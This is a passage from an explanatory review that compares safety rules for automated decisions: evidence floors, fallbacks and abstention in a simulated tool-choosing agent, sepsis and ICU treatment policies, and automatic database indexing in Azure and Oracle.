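2. It predicts each tool's result with 48 decision trees and can lower the score when the trees disagree.
3. It does nothing unless the best remaining score is above a threshold.

In the "noisy" setting, the approval status that the agent sees is wrong 15% of the time, and tools sometimes fail. Li trained the policies on 6,000 past decisions, tested them on 2,000 new tasks, and repeated this five times.

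| Policy | Coverage | Tasks completed | Unsafe outcomes per 100 tasks | Unsafe outcomes per 100 calls | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 73.07% | 57.77% | 0.50 | 0.7 | 0.5118 |
| Conservative version | 43.90% | 37.80% | 0.62 | 1.4 | 0.3409 |
| Hand-written rules | 59.38% | 54.67% | 0.87 | 1.5 | 0.4970 |
| Always the tool with full checks | 81.31% | 55.93% | 0 | 0 | 0.4562 |

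Almost all the lost points came from unfinished tasks. The conservative version completed 20 fewer tasks in every hundred, which lowered its score by 0.20 points per task, while lower fees added back only 0.03 points. A heavier penalty for unsafe outcomes would not have reversed the result, because the conservative version had more unsafe outcomes.

Over the 10,000 test tasks, unsafe outcomes rose from 50 to 62, which could be chance. The doubling of the rate per call is harder to dismiss as chance, because unsafe outcomes would have fallen to about 30 if the rules had held back calls at random. A second learning method showed the same pattern, with the rate per call rising from 1.1% to 2.0%.

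Doing nothing is never unsafe in this simulation, so the conservative version must sometimes have used a riskier tool than the plain one did. This may be because Li generated the records with a system that chose the cheapest available tool 70% of the time and otherwise chose at random. Cheap tools therefore easily reached the floor of five cases, while tools with full checks often did not. When the floor blocks a tool with full checks, a cheap one that skips them may have the best remaining score. Li doesn't break the results down far enough to confirm this.

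Li gives two other reasons for the poor result. One is that the floor divides the records too finely, because it groups situations by eight features, including the type of request, the approval status and the number of records involved. If a situation allows five options, random choice picks each one in 6% of cases, so the situation has to come up about 83 times for a costlier tool to be chosen this way five times. The 6,000 decisions would cover about 72 such situations if spread evenly.

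The other reason is that disagreement among the trees doesn't reliably reveal an outdated approval. The trees all receive the same false status, so they can all make the same mistake, like the neural networks that classified clothing as digits.

With only 600 past decisions, the plain learned policy averaged 0.4616 points and the conservative version averaged 0.1165. Always following the hand-written rules, which need no training data, would have earned 0.4970, more than four times as much as the conservative version.

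The safest policy in the table has no evidence rule. It always picks a tool that checks the approvals itself just before making a change. The policy's perfect record follows from how Li built that tool, and the checks raise its fees to 0.18 points per completed task, compared with 0.07 for the conservative version. But if the danger is an outdated approval, checking it again addresses the problem directly, unlike counting past cases.

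Li tested the three rules only together, so the results don't show how much of the loss came from the floor.

### Why falling back can be easier to evaluate than abstaining

Li also used 1,930 public requests in which the agent must pick the right function from a list, or decline if none fits. In one setting, Li kept a quarter of the options out of the records. The baseline was a simple method that matches words in the request to the function descriptions.

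It is sometimes possible to measure how much a new policy improves on a baseline even when neither policy's value can be measured. Suppose there are 1,000 server outages, 100 of them on database servers. The old rules replace database servers, but the records don't include the outcomes of those replacements. If a new policy also replaces the database servers and saves 2 minutes on each of the other 900 outages, it saves 1,800 minutes in total. The time the replacements take doesn't affect this total because it is the same under both policies.

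Now suppose the new policy waits on the database servers, which is known to take 14 minutes. If replacing one could take anything from 0 to 60 minutes, the total saving could be anything from 400 to 6,400 minutes. In general, the width of this range per case is

(highest possible outcome − lowest possible outcome) × average change in the probability of unrecorded actions

Here that is 60 × 10% = 6 minutes per outage, or 6,000 minutes in total.

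Li's fallback uses the new policy's choice only if the records can contain both that choice and the baseline's. Otherwise it uses the baseline's choice. With this fallback, the improvement over the baseline could be measured in all five runs with missing records, although neither policy's own value could. Abstaining whenever support was missing made the comparison less certain, leaving a range 0.21 points wide, compared with 0.13 for the learned policy without that rule.

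Li approved a new policy only if the lower bound on its improvement was above zero, and none of the 15 runs on public data met that condition. If a function was chosen in 10% of the records, each of those cases has to count tenfold. With scores from −1 to 1, each one's weighted score can then fall anywhere in a 20-point range. With 100 tasks, the standard bound that Li used would extend about 2.7 points either way, on a scale 2 points wide. Narrowing that to 0.05 points either way would take about 295,000 tasks, or 59,000 if the two policies agreed on 80% of them. Li's test sets had between 57 and 132 tasks.

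Like SPIBB, the fallback also keeps whatever risks the baseline has, and the comparison won't reveal them.

### Sepsis treatment

The AI Clinician, published in 2018, is a learned policy that suggests doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors for patients with sepsis. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, it learned from 17,083 intensive-care patients and sorts each patient into one of 750 states every four hours. With 25 possible treatments, there are 18,750 combinations of state and treatment, so many of them must have few past cases to learn from. Tang and colleagues' policy for the same task addressed this by requiring five past cases.

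In the original evaluation, fewer patients died when doctors' doses matched the system's suggestions. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care* takes this as a sign that such systems exceed "by many-fold the lifetime experience of human clinicians", but the comparison can't support that, because a system that ignores the patient entirely could produce the same result. Suppose a system always suggests a low dose, and doctors give low doses to mildly ill patients, 5% of whom die, and high doses to severely ill patients, 40% of whom die. The death rate would be 5% where doctors agreed with the system and 40% where they didn't. Adjusting for severity helps only to the extent that patients' records capture it.

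Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, tested the AI Clinician in a different way. Using expert opinion and earlier research, they defined four hazardous decisions and counted how often doctors had made them in past records:

| Hazardous decision | Times patients were at risk | Share in which doctors made it |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no fluid and no vasopressor, despite low blood pressure | 29,089 | 53.7% |
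| The highest vasopressor dose, despite high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid, despite low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | 661 | 53.8% |
| The highest fluid dose, despite normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | 9,409 | 37.4% |

The AI Clinician made fewer hazardous recommendations than the doctors in three of the four scenarios, and the difference in the third row was not statistically significant. The researchers then retrained it with a 30-point penalty for each hazardous decision, which reduced these decisions but did not eliminate them. Across 984,269 data points, doctors had made 21,489 hazardous decisions, the original system recommended 20,079, and the retrained system recommended 18,929, which is 12% fewer than the doctors made.

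Two of the four hazards are failures to treat. A rule that chose the mildest dose whenever support was limited or scores were close would not prevent them and might cause more. The retrained system instead recommended low doses of vasopressor more often. However, some of the doctors' "hazardous" decisions may have been sensible. Doctors left low blood pressure untreated more often in patients who were less sick overall, and there is no agreed threshold for low blood pressure.

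The same study shows how unreliable estimates of a policy's value can be. It estimated the value of the original AI Clinician's policy at 99.5 and the doctors' at 0. On the scale that Tang and colleagues used, that would mean that almost no patients die under the system's policy and about 50% die under the doctors', far above the recorded 14%. The counts of hazardous recommendations are more useful because anyone can check them against the records.

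*An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a system for treating low blood pressure that chooses among no treatment, fluid, vasopressors, or both fluid and vasopressors. It makes recommendations only for groups of similar patients in which doctors had given each of at least two treatments to more than ten patients. Only 19 groups qualified, and the system follows usual practice for patients in all other groups.

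This made the policy easier to evaluate, as Li's fallback did. The effective sample size measures how many equally weighted records an estimate is worth. It is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, so four records with weights of 9, 1, 1 and 1 count as only 144/84, or about 1.7. The three versions of the policy had effective sample sizes of 705 to 785, compared with 1,000 for current practice. Earlier attempts with the same data had a few hundred or less. Zhang and colleagues still warn that a promising estimate doesn't show that a policy is effective or safe.

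Their results also include a case the floor failed to catch. For the two groups with the most severe low blood pressure, two of the three versions recommended no treatment. The researchers think that, as in the sepsis task, treatment seemed to make little difference for patients who were likely to die anyway. Withholding treatment was common enough to pass the floor.

A minimum count can also block good advice. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* points out that AI systems that recommend treatments are meant to improve on current care, so some of their recommendations have to differ from what doctors usually do. Doctors then have to distinguish a better treatment from a harmful one, possibly without an explanation. A minimum count would reject both if doctors rarely use them.

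Neither Festor and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues treated patients on a system's advice or compared the same system with and without a minimum count, so their studies don't show whether the minimum protects patients.

### Automatic changes to databases

Database services can act on much less evidence because they can measure the result and undo the change. An index is a sorted copy of part of a table that lets a database find rows without reading the whole table. It speeds up some queries but slows down changes to the data, because the database has to update the index too. Microsoft's Azure SQL Database can create and remove indexes automatically. Das, Grbic and colleagues report in *Automatically Indexing Millions of Databases in Microsoft Azure SQL Database* that this has significantly improved the performance of hundreds of thousands of databases.

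SQLPerformance's *Automatic Index Management in Azure SQL Database* (2018) gives the evidence the service needed at the time:

- To create an index, it needed at least nine hours of data and another 12 hours of query records as a baseline.
- To remove an index as unused, it needed 90 days without a single use.

After creating an index, the service compares the processor time of the affected queries before and after. According to Microsoft's current documentation, this check takes 30 minutes to 72 hours, depending on how often the queries run. The service removes the index if queries get slower or don't improve significantly. It doesn't run this check when a customer creates a recommended index by typing the command directly. In 2018 Microsoft was turning automatic tuning on for existing databases, but automatic index creation and removal are now off by default in Azure SQL Database.

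About 11% of the indexes that the service created later had to be removed because they slowed queries down. *Understanding and Detecting Query Performance Regression in Practical Index Tuning* (Wu, Dutt and colleagues, 2025) reports this figure, citing Das and colleagues. The evidence collected beforehand was therefore often not enough, and the check caught mistakes only after customers' queries had slowed down. The figure doesn't include good indexes that the service never created.

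In their own offline tests, Wu and colleagues tuned 724 queries one at a time. Total running time fell by 47%, but 46 queries got slower. In one real customer's workload, four of 21 queries slowed down and total time rose by 17%. Many of the worst slowdowns occurred because the database underestimated how many rows a step would produce. A new index then made fetching matching rows one at a time look fast, when that method is quick for ten rows but very slow for ten million. A detector that checks for this pattern before the index exists did better than detectors based on machine learning, which often fail on databases unlike those in their training data.

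Oracle tests an index before any customer's query can use it. Chakkappen, Kunjibettu and colleagues, in *Automatic Indexing in Oracle* (2025), describe a feature that has been in production for more than six years. It works as follows:

1. Describe a possible index to the database without building it, and see whether the database would use it for past queries.
2. If so, build the index but keep it hidden from customers' queries.
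3. Run the past queries in the background with the hidden index and compare the results with earlier runs. Stop any query that takes much longer than it used to.
4. Make the index visible only if a query improves by more than a set threshold and the daily saving exceeds the cost of keeping the index up to date.

If an index helps one query but slows another, Oracle blocks the slowed query from using it instead of removing the index. In a test on business software that already had about 3,600 indexes, the system tried 259 more and made 59 visible, and performance improved by 15%. Chakkappen and colleagues acknowledge that an index can fail the threshold if it gives each query only a small gain, even if it would help the workload as a whole.

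Hidden indexes can slow a database down because it still has to update them. In one workload, Oracle built 24 indexes that never became visible but seemed to slow the system down. The engineers added a check that compares the work of updating an index with the most work it could save. If a query reads 10,000 blocks of data a day, an index can save at most 10,000 reads. If updating it would take 12,000, Oracle can reject it without a trial. With this check, Oracle no longer built any of the 24.

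Oracle keeps records of past queries for 373 days so that it doesn't remove an index needed only for a year-end report. Azure's 90-day period could miss such a report, just as Google Cloud's could miss the accountant's permission. These results come from Oracle's own tests, and the company doesn't disclose figures from customers' use of the feature.

### What each test can show

To show whether a rule reduces harm, a test should change only that rule, count the harm, and include the cost of not acting. The tests meet these requirements to different degrees:

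| Test | What changed | Harm measured | Cost of not acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIBB simulations | Floor compared with no floor | Lower reward in the worst runs | Included in the reward |
| Deoxys fallback test | Fallback only | Interruptions to customers | Included in downtime |
| Set-valued policies for fertility treatment | Width of the margin | None | Not measured |
| Li's simulated tools | Floor, disagreement penalty and threshold together | Unsafe outcomes | Lost points for unfinished tasks |
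| Retrained AI Clinician | Penalty for four hazards | Hazardous recommendations, not patient outcomes | Two hazards are failures to treat |
| Azure's indexing figures | Nothing, since they describe normal operation | Indexes removed because queries slowed down | Not measured |
| Oracle's check on updating costs | That check | Slower operations | Not reported separately |

A test that counted only wrong function calls would give a perfect score to a policy that never acts. Overall accuracy can also overrate such a policy. In Li's public data, a policy that always declines gets 69% of requests right, because most of them have no suitable function. Li therefore averages the success rate on requests that need a function and the rate on those that don't, which gives this policy only 50%. Two small language models made the opposite mistake. They picked the right function for 46 and 59 of the 72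 requests that needed one, but did not correctly decline any of the 128 that didn't.

Systems with different coverage are also hard to compare, because acting less often usually causes less harm even if the choice of cases is no better. Suppose one rule restarts 600 servers in 1,000 outages and 12 restarts cause harm, while a stricter rule restarts 300 and five cause harm. If only two of the first rule's 300 highest-scoring restarts were harmful, the first rule is better at equal coverage, and raising its threshold would prevent more harm than switching to the stricter rule.

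Researchers can make this comparison by having each system rank its proposed actions from most to least certain, then counting the harm in the top 20%, 40% and 60% of all cases, using the same cases for every system. Li recommends such a comparison for future work but did not do one. A simpler check is to hold back the same number of actions at random, which would have left about 30 unsafe outcomes in Li's test instead of 62. For the Deoxys fallback, this would mean sending a random 2.3% of requests to the old rules. If that prevented as many interruptions, the uncertainty measure would be adding nothing.

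Comparing rules at equal coverage shows which one chooses better cases, but not how often a system should act. In one of Oracle's tests, engineers removed 12 indexes from a small database to imitate one that a customer had never tuned. The automatic system added four indexes, and throughput rose from 46 to 689 transactions per second. A threshold strict enough to block all four would have avoided any slowdown a new index can cause, but it would also have kept throughput at 46 transactions per second.
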